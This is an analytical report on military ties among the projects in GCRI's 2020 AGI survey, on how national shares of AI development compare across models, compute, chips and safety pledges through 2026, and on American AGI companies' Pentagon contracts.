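| Sigma | University of Southern California | United States | ONR, Army, Air Force Office of Scientific Research | 1 |
| Soar | University of Michigan and SoarTech | United States | Air Force, Army and Navy laboratories, DARPA | 4 |
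| China Brain Project | Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | Academy of Military Medical Sciences | 1 |
| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence (RCBII) | Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | Academy of Military Medical Sciences | 1 |

Six of the nine ties are grade 1. The other three are grade 4 and involve simulated pilots and other military software, terrorism analysis, and assigning sailors to jobs. ONR funded five of the seven American projects and is the most common military sponsor on the list.

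The nine projects also overlap, leaving about six independent groups. Paul Rosenbloom, who leads Sigma, used to co-lead Soar. Researchers once combined ACT-R and Leabra in a joint project called SAL. The two Chinese projects share a parent organisation and a military partner.

Some of the evidence for military ties is old. A project had to show activity since the start of 2018 to be on the 2020 list, but Fitzgerald and colleagues set no such limit for military ties. For ACT-R they cite ONR funding reported in a 2016 paper and a list of past and present collaborators that includes the US Military Academy. For Cyc's terrorism contract they cite a 2005 paper, and LIDA's tie comes from its predecessor. The nine projects were therefore active in 2020 and had a military tie at some point, but fewer than nine may have had one in 2020.

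Fitzgerald and colleagues applied this standard unevenly. The Robot Brain Project began while its leader worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs components of American nuclear weapons. They coded the project as unspecified because the connection appeared inactive, yet they gave LIDA a "yes" for a past program. They may have treated Sandia differently because it belongs to the Department of Energy and is not strictly part of the military, but they don't say so.

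The Chinese ties are recent but weak, and neither shows that the Chinese armed forces were interested in AGI. The China Brain Project covers basic neuroscience and brain disease as well as brain-inspired computing, so a military medical academy could have joined it for the medical research alone. The evidence for the RCBII's tie is a single joint paper.

None of the four largest projects is on the list. The Human Brain Project is marked as having no military ties, and Blue Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI are marked as unspecified. In 2018 some DeepMind researchers pledged not to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but the pledge didn't rule out other military work.

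Military ties were most common among medium-sized projects, which had about 15 to 30 full-time staff. Five of these 13 projects had ties, compared with three of the 23 small-medium projects and one of the 30 small ones. Based on the upper limits of their size classes, the nine projects had at most about 200 full-time staff in total. The four largest projects in the field each had more than 100, so projects with known military ties made up a smaller share of the field's staff than of its projects (one in eight).

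### From ten ties in 2017 to nine in 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues count ten projects with military ties in 2017, but they name only nine: ACT-R, CLARION, DSO-CA, Icarus, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma, SNePS and Soar. They then say that three of the 2017 projects had stopped by 2020 and that two others had gained a tie. Starting from the nine they name, this would give eight ties in 2020, one too few. Starting from ten gives the right answer:

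10 − 3 + 2 = 9

The missing project is almost certainly Cyc, the only one on the 2020 list that is neither on the 2017 list nor one of the two described as new ties. The appendices mark every project whose military code changed between the surveys. The China Brain Project and the RCBII changed to "yes", and Animats and Alice in Wonderland changed from "no" to "unspecified" under the new rules. These four changes match the total in the main text. Cyc has a "yes" with no change marked, so Baum must also have coded it "yes" in 2017.

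With Cyc restored to the count, nine of the ten projects with military ties in 2017 were American, and the other was Singapore's DSO-CA. The American share fell to seven of nine in the later survey because two American projects closed and two Chinese projects gained ties.

No project lost its military tie while remaining active. DSO-CA, Icarus and SNePS left the list because they stopped, each after its leader left or retired, so their removal doesn't suggest that armed forces were losing interest in such research. The two Chinese additions are equally weak evidence of growing interest. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat both as changes in the projects after 2017, but their evidence is two publications from 2018, and the collaborations could have begun earlier.

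The share of projects with military ties fell more than the number did. Ten of Baum's 45 projects had a tie, or 22 per cent. On the fuller list for 2017 it was ten of 70, or 14 per cent, and in 2020 it was nine of 72, or 12.5 per cent. Most of the fall in the share came from the wider search, which added 25 projects to the 2017 list, mostly small companies, and found no military ties among them.

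### How large the share could be

One in eight is the share of projects with a known tie, and it is a minimum. Besides the nine projects with ties, two projects met the standard for a "no" and 61 were unspecified. If *u* is the fraction of the 61 that had a tie, the true share is:

(9 + 61*u*) / 72

The data don't show how many of the 61 projects had military ties, so the share of all projects with such ties could be anywhere from 12.5 per cent, if none of the 61 did, to 97 per cent, if all of them did. It would be about 21 per cent if one in ten did, and about 34 per cent if one in four did.

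The top of this range isn't believable. Of the 61 unspecified projects, 29 were small, and several of those were each one person's hobby. If none of the 29 had a tie, the maximum falls to 41 projects out of 72, or 57 per cent. This assumption could be wrong in a few cases. Both founders of Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, had served in the military and had written an article about AGI as a possible military technology. This suggests that a small company could have wanted a military tie, though it isn't evidence of one.

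What is known about the unspecified projects also varies widely. OpenCog had published concerns about military AGI but had not ruled out working with armed forces. Facebook appeared to have no US defence contracts, yet Fitzgerald and colleagues coded its CommAI project as unspecified too. HTM, a brain-inspired system from the company Numenta, had appeared in a 2008 student thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, but a student can use published software without the developer dealing with the military.

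All seven American projects with military ties offered some source code to outsiders, five openly and two on request. Many projects without ties did the same. An armed force could therefore use AGI research that it had never funded, and neither survey could detect this.

Nine of the 11 projects with a definite answer, or 82 per cent, had a military tie. This figure has no value as an estimate for the whole field, because the strict rule for a "no", which avoids wrongly clearing projects of ties, made a "no" far harder to get than a "yes".

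### Whether the ties are concentrated in the United States

The United States led 32 of the 72 projects (44 per cent) and seven of the nine with military ties (78 per cent). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because if the nine ties were spread at random among the 72 projects, seven or more would fall to American projects only about 4 per cent of the time.

China, however, had a higher rate, with ties in two of its five projects (40 per cent), compared with seven of 32 in the United States (22 per cent). This difference could easily be chance. If the nine ties fell at random among the 37 projects led from the two countries, China's five would get at least two about 35 per cent of the time. Both Chinese ties also come from one parent organisation, which weakens the comparison further.

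Dividing the projects by type of host as well as by country gives a clearer picture.

| Hosts | Projects | With a known military tie |
|---|---|---|
| American universities | 8 | 6 |
| Other American hosts | 24 | 1 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2 | 2 |
| Other Chinese hosts | 3 | 0 |
| Universities in other countries | 7 | 0 |
| Other hosts elsewhere, or no known location | 28 | 0 |

Every American project with a known military tie was at a university except Cyc. The only two American university projects without a tie, NARS and its offshoot ANSNA, came from the same laboratory at Temple University. In 2017, Baum similarly found that most projects with military ties were American academic groups with military funding.

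Part of this pattern arises because some ties are easier to find than others. American researchers with a military grant normally have to acknowledge it in their papers, and Fitzgerald and colleagues checked acknowledgements, among other sources. Companies publish fewer papers and do not routinely name their customers. For Google and Facebook, two of the largest, the team checked a public database of US government contracts, but it cites no equivalent source for Baidu or Tencent.

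Searching in English made military ties outside the United States even harder to find. American papers usually name the funding agency, but the sponsor named by a foreign project may not show whether the money is military. AIDEUS, a Russian project active in 2017, credited a numbered grant from the "Government of Russian Federation". Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this was probably not military money but could not confirm it.

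This bias can't explain why American universities differ from universities in other countries. Researchers at the seven university projects elsewhere also publish in English and acknowledge their funders, yet the survey found no military ties at any of them, compared with six of the eight American university projects. Two of the seven had said publicly that they did no military work. The funding named in recent papers from another, the French project FLOWERS, came mainly from government science foundations. The numbers are small, but the gap is large and fits the long history of ONR and DARPA grants to American laboratories.

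It is much harder to say whether American companies were more involved with armed forces than Chinese ones. The survey found one military tie among the 24 American projects outside universities and none among the three Chinese projects outside the Academy of Sciences. A few undisclosed contracts would change either figure substantially.

### Whether any military was pursuing AGI for strategic purposes

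Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from these ties that the public record showed no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. Most of the known ties were for basic research. The main exceptions, Cyc and Soar, were doing modest tactical work. The projects were also fairly small, and the survey found no large government project of any kind.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found further support in the projects' stated goals, which they inferred the projects and their host institutions had chosen, rather than the militaries. Eight of the nine projects listed advancing knowledge as a goal, and Cyc listed humanitarian goals. The inference is plausible but adds little, because no project of any kind in the survey listed military advantage as a goal, and a university laboratory would probably describe its work as science whatever its sponsor hoped to do with it.

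Fitzgerald and colleagues did not cover secret programmes, and they acknowledged that a military trying to dominate the world with AGI would probably hide its aims. They also acknowledged that the mundane work they had found could be a preliminary step. DARPA had research programmes at the time, such as µBRAIN and CREATE, on brain-inspired computing and autonomous systems. Neither mentioned AGI, but both could contribute to it.

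They in effect replied by limiting their conclusion to what was public. They thought undisclosed private projects were more likely than secret military ones, and they recommended continued vigilance about military and other government programmes. This is reasonable, but the executive summary goes further, saying that the absence of large government projects suggests that no government was "aggressively pursuing AGI for its strategic advantage" at the time. The survey can't support that claim, because its method would not have detected a classified programme even if one existed. Finding none should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely it is that there was one.

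The data are better evidence of what armed forces were doing openly. A military that prioritized AGI might have expanded its support for researchers already working on it. The survey found no American project that gained a military tie between 2017 and 2020, and no sign that any military had taken over one of the larger projects.

Singapore's main defence research agency was running its own AGI project in 2017. That year's AGI Conference included a paper on the DSO Cognitive Architecture, so a military can pursue AGI openly. The project appeared to stop when its leader left for another government agency. Singapore would probably have found a new leader if it had considered the work vital to its security.

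The US military was also investing in other kinds of AI. Ilachinski (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the Department of Defense's latest spending on AI and the creation of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. None of this counted as an AGI project under the survey's rules. The rule on deep learning matters most here, because it would have excluded even a large, capable military laboratory that never declared AGI as its aim. The finding that no military was openly pursuing AGI therefore applies mainly to cognitive architectures, brain simulations and groups that had declared that aim.

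## Counting AGI developers since large language models, 2021 to 2026

The rule that kept most deep-learning groups off the 2020 list was already becoming hard to justify when the survey team collected its data. OpenAI had published GPT-3, a large language model, in May 2020, a month before most of the data collection began. Within about three years, large language models had become the main route to general AI. Companies that GCRI had left out, or that did not yet exist in 2020, were naming AGI or superintelligence as their goal.

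Researchers have since counted models, large training runs, chips and signatures on safety pledges. The United States has the largest share of each. China's share varies much more by measure, from about 6 to 32 per cent.

### Why the survey method stopped fitting

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Predicting well across a large part of the internet requires some grasp of grammar, facts, arithmetic and computer code. Developers found that one network could translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs without being designed separately for each task. It also tended to improve as they gave it more text, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

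This approach to generality differs from that of most projects on the 2020 list. Builders of a cognitive architecture such as Soar work out by hand how the parts of a mind should fit together, whereas builders of a language model train a fairly simple network on a very large amount of data, from which it learns much of what it can do. The approach also works beyond text. Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* describes DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could do 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm.

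Dropping the rule was impractical in 2020, because Fitzgerald and colleagues could not have examined every deep-learning group. It is even less practical now, because there are too many projects to examine one by one. GitHub, where the team found 11 of its new projects, had 5.6 million AI projects by 2025, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

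Keeping the rule doesn't work either. It made sense when few deep-learning groups said they were trying to build AGI. Now it would count a company that uses the term to attract investors, but might miss one that trains equally capable models and avoids the term because it sounds like science fiction.

The figure of 72 has nevertheless stayed in use. Glenn, a futurist at the Millennium Project, a research group, puts it under the heading "Current Situation" in a paper that mentions events of December 2022, though he gives the year of the survey. On the next page, he lists Alibaba and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence among the organisations driving AGI research. Neither had a project among the 72, so a reader who took that figure as the current total would miss both. By the time Glenn wrote, the Beijing academy had built Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters.

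### Notable models

The AI Index counts models rather than developers, using a database of "notable" models from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Epoch's staff select the models by hand for reasons such as a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or a large number of citations. None of these criteria concerns generality, so a notable model may have nothing to do with AGI. Stanford HAI cautions that the database is not a complete count of models.

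There were 95 notable models in 2025. American institutions contributed to 50 of them, Chinese institutions to 30 and South Korean ones to five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there, so a model can count for more than one country.

Three companies released 42 of the 95 models: OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11). Anthropic released seven, xAI five, and DeepSeek and South Korea's LG AI Research four each. South Korea led no AGI project on the 2020 list.

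The British figure depends heavily on the rules for assigning a country. GCRI treated DeepMind, which was based in London at the time of both counts, as British. The AI Index lists DeepMind's models under Google in its table of organisations, and it seems to assign nearly all of Google's models to the United States, since it credits the United Kingdom with only one model.

Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's total had doubled, from 15 models in 2024 to 30 in 2025, while the American total had grown more modestly. Fudan University's summary of the AI Index lists 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. Together, these figures suggest a sudden Chinese surge.

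Stanford HAI, however, found that the number of new models fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025. The two accounts conflict because Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, so each edition of the AI Index revises past years. The 2026 edition lists 98 notable models for 2024. Fudan's American and Chinese figures for that year add up to 55, and other countries are unlikely to account for the other 43. Most of the apparent doubling therefore probably comes from comparing an old, incomplete count with a newer, fuller one. The apparent growth from 45 AGI projects to 72 had the same cause.

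The 2025 figures have also changed. The published chapter uses a copy of the database from 12 February 2026. In November 2026, the web page for the same chapter listed 59 American and 35 Chinese models, and Stanford HAI did not explain the difference there. The ratio of American to Chinese models is about 1.7 to one in both versions, so it is more stable than either country's total.

A count of models has the same weakness as a count of projects, because every entry counts equally. A company that releases a family of models in several sizes can score higher than one that concentrates on a single large model. This may make Alibaba look stronger than it is, since in 2025 it released almost as many notable models as Google and as many as Anthropic and DeepSeek combined. The count is a poor measure of which company is closest to a general system.

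### Models above a computing threshold

Another way to leave out small efforts is to count only models that took a lot of computing to train. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic. Training at that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Epoch's researchers search model repositories, company announcements and non-English media, with particular attention to Chinese sources. This improves on GCRI's English searches, though Our World in Data warns that the list may still miss secretive developers.

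The threshold of 10²³ FLOP was demanding in 2020, when GPT-3 exceeded it by a factor of about three, but it is now low. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, a thousand times the threshold. If current trends continue, Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold that only frontier models exceed in one year will therefore include many other models a few years later.

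These are also counts of models, and a single developer may have several above the threshold. The number of separate developers would be more useful for questions about competition or regulation, because thirty models could come from five companies or from thirty.

Counting training compute instead of models gives more weight to the largest runs. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's notable models up to August 2026, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all of this compute. American developers appear to have used more than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI says the comparison for recent years can't be fully substantiated because the American companies do not report their figures. When a developer publishes no figures, Epoch estimates the compute from the developer's hardware or, failing that, from the model's test results.

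### Computing capacity

Chips are easier to trace than training runs because they cross borders and companies report their sales. Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by October 2026, 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China, including Chinese-made chips.

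Epoch AI reported an earlier estimate for clusters of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. The later estimate of 10 per cent for China used a different method, so the lower figure does not mean that China's share fell.

Smuggling is a large source of error in the Chinese figure. American export controls bar the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but some arrive anyway. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's computing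 capacity.

Even the upper estimate of 1.6 million H100-equivalents would give China only about 9 per cent of the world total, which was about 17.1 million at the end of 2025. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses the company's own chips and has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that Epoch ranks as the world's largest.

Counting data centres instead of chips gives a misleading comparison of countries' AI computing, because a small office facility counts the same as a campus the size of Colossus 2. The United States has 5,427 data centres, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449, but hardly anyone thinks that Germany has more AI computing than China.

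The location of chips is also only loosely related to who is trying to build AGI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out. Epoch AI argues that most AI computing probably does not go to the leading developers, although their share is growing. Capacity shows what a country's companies could do if they used their chips for the largest training runs, but not how many of them intend to.

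### Signatories of safety commitments

The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments come closer to a list of developers. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had two each, and Canada, France and China (Zhipu) had one each.

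Two more American companies (Magic and Nvidia) and two more Chinese companies (MiniMax and 01.AI) signed later. This brought the total to 20 signatories, of which 11 were American and three were Chinese.

The list depends on who was willing to sign as well as on who builds advanced models. It omits DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance but includes IBM and Samsung, which are not leading contenders to build AGI. South Korea co-hosted the summit, which may help explain its two signatories. This is the weakest of the four measures of national shares, and a low Chinese figure reflects diplomacy more than the amount of research in China.

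### How the national shares compare

The table puts the measures side by side. The last column divides the American share by the Chinese one.

| Measure | Date | United States | China | Elsewhere or unknown | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared AGI projects, by lead country | 2020 | 44% | 7% | 49% | 6.4 |
| Notable models | 2025 | 53% | 32% | about 16% | 1.7 |
| AI computing capacity added since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | 7.2 |
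| Performance of graphics-processor clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | 5 |
| Original signatories of the Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 56% | 6% | 38% | 9 |

The percentages for notable models are approximate because some models count for more than one country.

The United States leads on every measure, with at least 44 per cent of the total in each row. The size of its lead over China depends almost entirely on the measure, and is narrow in models and wide in chips. The two leads can differ because a developer with fewer chips can still train a good model, and Chinese developers have had strong reasons to use their chips efficiently.

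The United States and China appear close on measures of quality. In March 2026 the best American model, from Anthropic, led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, and Stanford HAI (2026) notes that DeepSeek's R1 had briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. China leads in publications, citations and patents granted. It produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

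Investment and revenue figures give the opposite impression. The Next Web reported that American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion for Chinese private investment. The true gap is probably smaller, because these figures leave out government funding. The gap in revenue is also large, and that comparison is less affected by the omission. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

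Countries other than these two have lost the most ground. In 2020 they led nearly half of the declared projects, if those with no known location are included. NATO members other than the United States, together with Australia and Japan, led 17 of the 72. In the 2025 data for notable models, Europe has two. GCRI's count overstated how widely the work was spread, because it gave a Belgian start-up the same weight as DeepMind. Still, the claim that AGI research is concentrated in "the United States and its allies" now depends much more on the United States and less on its allies.

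### From universities to companies

Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, or 91.6 per cent. Five came from companies and universities working together, two from other kinds of organisation, and one from universities working without a company.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2020 survey, in which 15 of 72 projects were at least partly academic, because they count models rather than projects. A university group can run a project for decades without producing a notable model. But the AI Index's own longer series also shows the change. Carnegie Mellon, one of the most productive universities, contributed to 25 notable models between 2014 and 2025, while OpenAI released 19 in 2025 alone.

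Universities still help develop notable models. Tsinghua University contributed to four in 2025 and the University of Illinois to three. Only one notable model that year was purely academic, so they must have done most of this work with partners outside universities.

The cost of computing is the main reason for the shift. A training run of 10²³ FLOP costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a well-funded laboratory might be able to afford. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least hundreds of millions. Newer chips lower the price, but not enough for an ordinary research grant to cover such a run. The electricity alone would be a problem, since Stanford HAI reports that training Grok 3 drew more than 100 million watts.

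Companies can pay for training because sales of their current general models help fund the next ones, a source of income universities don't have. Epoch AI found that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI increase their computing power faster than the world as a whole. The evidence for Baum's profit-R&D synergy was too thin to judge in 2020 but is much stronger now, at least for revenue.

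Staff have moved in the same direction, though the evidence on AGI researchers is limited to five or six careers, too few to establish a trend. Among the academic leaders whose projects stopped between 2017 and 2020, Itamar Arel went to the chip company Syntiant and to McD Tech Labs, which belonged to McDonald's. Joscha Bach, who had led the MicroPsi architecture at Harvard, went to a company called the AI Foundation. Others stayed in universities or retired. It is also hard to separate the effect of salaries from that of access to computing, since a researcher who wants to train very large models has to work somewhere that has enough chips.

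Part of the industrial share may also come from how Epoch chooses its models. One criterion is a state-of-the-art result, which for language models increasingly requires a large training run, so a university group with a clever idea and a small model is less likely to qualify. This selection method would exaggerate the decline of academic research in general, but not the decline of universities as builders of the most capable systems.

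The shift has made the field harder to survey. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 and released it as open source for only four. In 2020, about half of the declared AGI projects had at least some source code online. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers training code for individual models and the second covers any code from a project, but anyone repeating GCRI's survey would find less public material on the most important projects.

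### Developers that name AGI or superintelligence as a goal

GCRI's surveys were based on what developers were trying to do, which none of these substitutes records. The table below applies that part of their method to well-known companies and institutes. It includes an organisation if it, or its leader speaking about its work, has named AGI, superintelligence or human-like intelligence as an aim. The date given is that of the statement, which is not always the organisation's first.

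| Organisation | Led from | Date | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 2018 | To "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI" (charter) |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | China | 2019 | To make machines think like humans |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | China | 2020 | To create general intelligent agents |
| DeepSeek | China | 2023 | To "unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" |
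| xAI | United States | 2023 | To build "a good AGI" (Elon Musk, founder) |
| Safe Superintelligence | United States | 2024 | "One goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" |
| Moonshot AI | China | 2024 | To reach AGI (Yang Zhilin, founder) |
| Alibaba | China | 2025 | To pursue AGI as its main objective in AI (Eddie Wu, chief executive) |
| ByteDance | China | 2025 | To find new approaches to general intelligence (Seed research team) |
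| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | 2025 | "Exploring the frontiers of AGI" |
| Meta | United States | 2025 | To "bring personal superintelligence to everyone" (Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive) |
| Microsoft | United States | 2025 | To work towards "humanist superintelligence" (Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI) |
| MiniMax | China | 2025 | To advance AI towards AGI (share prospectus) |
| Reflection AI | United States | 2025 | To build superintelligent autonomous systems |

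This illustrative roster comes from testing a short list of prominent names, with no search for obscure ones, so it cannot be compared with the 72 or expressed as a percentage of them. The split of seven Chinese organisations, six American and one British does not measure national shares, because a longer list of candidates would change it.

The field has turned over quickly. Six of the 14 organisations on the roster (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Reflection, Safe Superintelligence and xAI) did not exist when GCRI's team finished its main data collection in September 2020. Only four had a project on the 2020 list: OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, then called Facebook. Alibaba has changed its position since GCRI looked for an AGI project there and found none.

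Anthropic is the most awkward omission from a test based on the word "AGI", because its model was the best in the world in March 2026 by the AI Index's comparison. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2024 that he disliked the term, which he found imprecise and burdened with hype, and preferred "powerful AI". He described powerful AI as more capable than a Nobel prizewinner across most fields, which would meet almost any definition of AGI. GCRI's wider test, which also admitted research meant to produce AGI under another name, would probably include Anthropic.

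Mistral, the leading French developer, is easier to exclude. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI and compared talk of it to talk of creating God. Yet Mistral trains general-purpose language models by much the same methods as the companies in the table. Sakana AI in Tokyo is harder to place. It presents its work as AI inspired by nature, and its best-known system, the AI Scientist, is an attempt to automate research. Someone who thinks automated research leads to AGI might include Sakana.

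Baidu and Tencent were both on the 2020 list, each on fairly weak evidence. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, and neither company has made AGI as central to its public identity as Alibaba has. This count excludes both, though someone else could reasonably include them.

A statement is also weak evidence that an organisation is working on AGI, so GCRI looked for signs of actual work too. Most organisations in the table easily meet that criterion because they have released models that anyone can examine. Safe Superintelligence is an exception. When it opened in 2024, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. There is little visible progress by which to assess a company like that, however serious it may be.

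### What became of the projects on the 2020 list

Of the 70 projects that GCRI's second survey traced to 2017, 57 were still active three years later. If the 72 projects of 2020 stopped at the same rate over the next six years, about 48 would still be active at the end of 2026. This is a rough estimate, and the real number could be lower because many of the projects added in 2020 were very small companies and several of the academic leaders were near retirement.

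Of the four largest projects, the two that simulated brains have ended. The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023 when its ten years of European funding ran out. It left behind a set of shared research tools called EBRAINS, but no simulation of a whole human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and its founder, Henry Markram, took the work to a new nonprofit, the Open Brain Institute.

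The other two, DeepMind and OpenAI, are now among the main developers of general-purpose models. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, to form Google DeepMind. The survey counted DeepMind among its 72 projects but left out Google Brain, which was larger. OpenAI still combines a nonprofit with a for-profit business. In October 2025 its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, under the control of the original nonprofit.

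The next size class had two projects, Vicarious and Microsoft's AI research group. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022, and most of the team joined Intrinsic, a unit that makes software for industrial robots. Microsoft has since set up a separate superintelligence team under Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Facebook's CommAI has no direct successor, but Meta combined its work on advanced models in 2025 as Meta Superintelligence Labs.

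Some smaller projects have adapted their plans. Numenta, the company behind the brain-inspired system HTM, announced the Thousand Brains Project in 2024 to develop its theory of the brain as open-source software. SingularityNET, which used to advertise AGI, joined two other blockchain companies that year in an Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and now advertises superintelligence, which goes beyond AGI.

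The cognitive architecture projects have been losing their founders, as Fitzgerald and colleagues expected. Doug Lenat, who had worked on Cyc since 1984, and Stan Franklin, who led LIDA, both died in 2023. Both projects were among the nine with known military ties. Even if all nine had closed, the number of AGI developers working with armed forces could still have risen, because most of the companies that now lead the field were not among them.

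## American AGI companies and the Pentagon, 2018 to 2026

By the end of 2026 most of the leading American AGI developers had agreed to supply the US Defense Department, which President Trump has rebranded the Department of War. They included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, neither of which had a known military tie in GCRI's second survey. The department was mostly buying access to general-purpose models and paying companies to adapt them to military work. There was no public sign that it was paying any of these companies to pursue AGI.

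### Company limits on military work

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders secured an agreement that its technology would not be used for military or intelligence purposes, as its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015. The agreement covered only DeepMind, so the rest of Google was free to take defence contracts.

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Defense Department effort to have software identify objects in drone footage. After news of the contract came out in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the next year. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that broke international norms. Under these principles, Google would keep working with armed forces in other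 areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The principles did not bar sales to the military, so Google could still hold extensive defence contracts at the time of the 2020 survey.

OpenAI and Meta had broader bans on paper. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited military use and espionage. Between January 2024 and February 2025, all three companies changed their positions.

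| Company | Date | Change in the company's own text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | New usage policies dropped the ban on "military and warfare" but kept one on developing or using weapons |
| Meta | 4 November 2024 | A post by Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, opened Llama to US defence and security agencies and their contractors |
| Google | 4 February 2025 | New AI principles dropped the list of applications that Google would not pursue |

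OpenAI said it had revised its rules to make them clearer, and it was already working with DARPA on cybersecurity. Meta exempted the US government from its ban but kept the ban for everyone else. Google went furthest, and Hassabis argued in the post he co-wrote announcing the change that democracies should lead the development of AI. By then the 2014 agreement protected little, because the merged Google DeepMind was building Gemini, which Google sells to all its customers, including governments. About 200 of the laboratory's staff had signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts.

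The companies relaxed these limits before the armed forces were buying much. In November 2024, Fortune reported that much of the military's work with generative AI seemed to be small projects and tests, many of them for routine office tasks. Existing military revenue therefore doesn't explain the changes well, though expected revenue may.

Anthropic had no comparable reversal. It was one of the first AGI companies to supply the Pentagon, with which it later had a dispute. The company says it has supported government work on classified networks since June 2024, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*. The journalist Jack Poulson reports that it had worked with the Central Intelligence Agency since at least late 2023.

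### The awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for combat, intelligence and business systems (CDAO, 2025). The office called its approach "commercial-first", meaning that it would adapt products already on the market where it could.

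The four contracts' ceilings add up to $800 million, which is the most the department may spend on them. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) explains that the four companies would compete for task orders, the department's requests for particular pieces of work. A company that won no orders could receive very little.

For example, the department committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, or 1 per cent of the contract's $200 million ceiling, according to the contract notice reproduced by the procurement database HigherGov. The department had first announced the award in June, and the money came from its research and development budget. Later orders may have been much larger, but headlines about a "$200 million contract" described what OpenAI might earn.

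In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations on computer networks, gave OpenAI a smaller, one-year contract for "AI platform training", worth up to $3.5 million. HigherGov lists the full amount as obligated, so this contract committed more money at once than the larger one. Poulson asked OpenAI how it had handled any conflict of interest, since it had earlier recruited Paul Nakasone, a former head of the command, but he received no reply.

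The department and OpenAI described the $200 million award differently. The contract notice refers to prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's account, which The Washington Times quotes, mentions health care for service members and their families, purchasing data, and cyber defence. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the agreement is broad enough to cover all of these uses, but OpenAI did not say on its blog that the contract covered combat.

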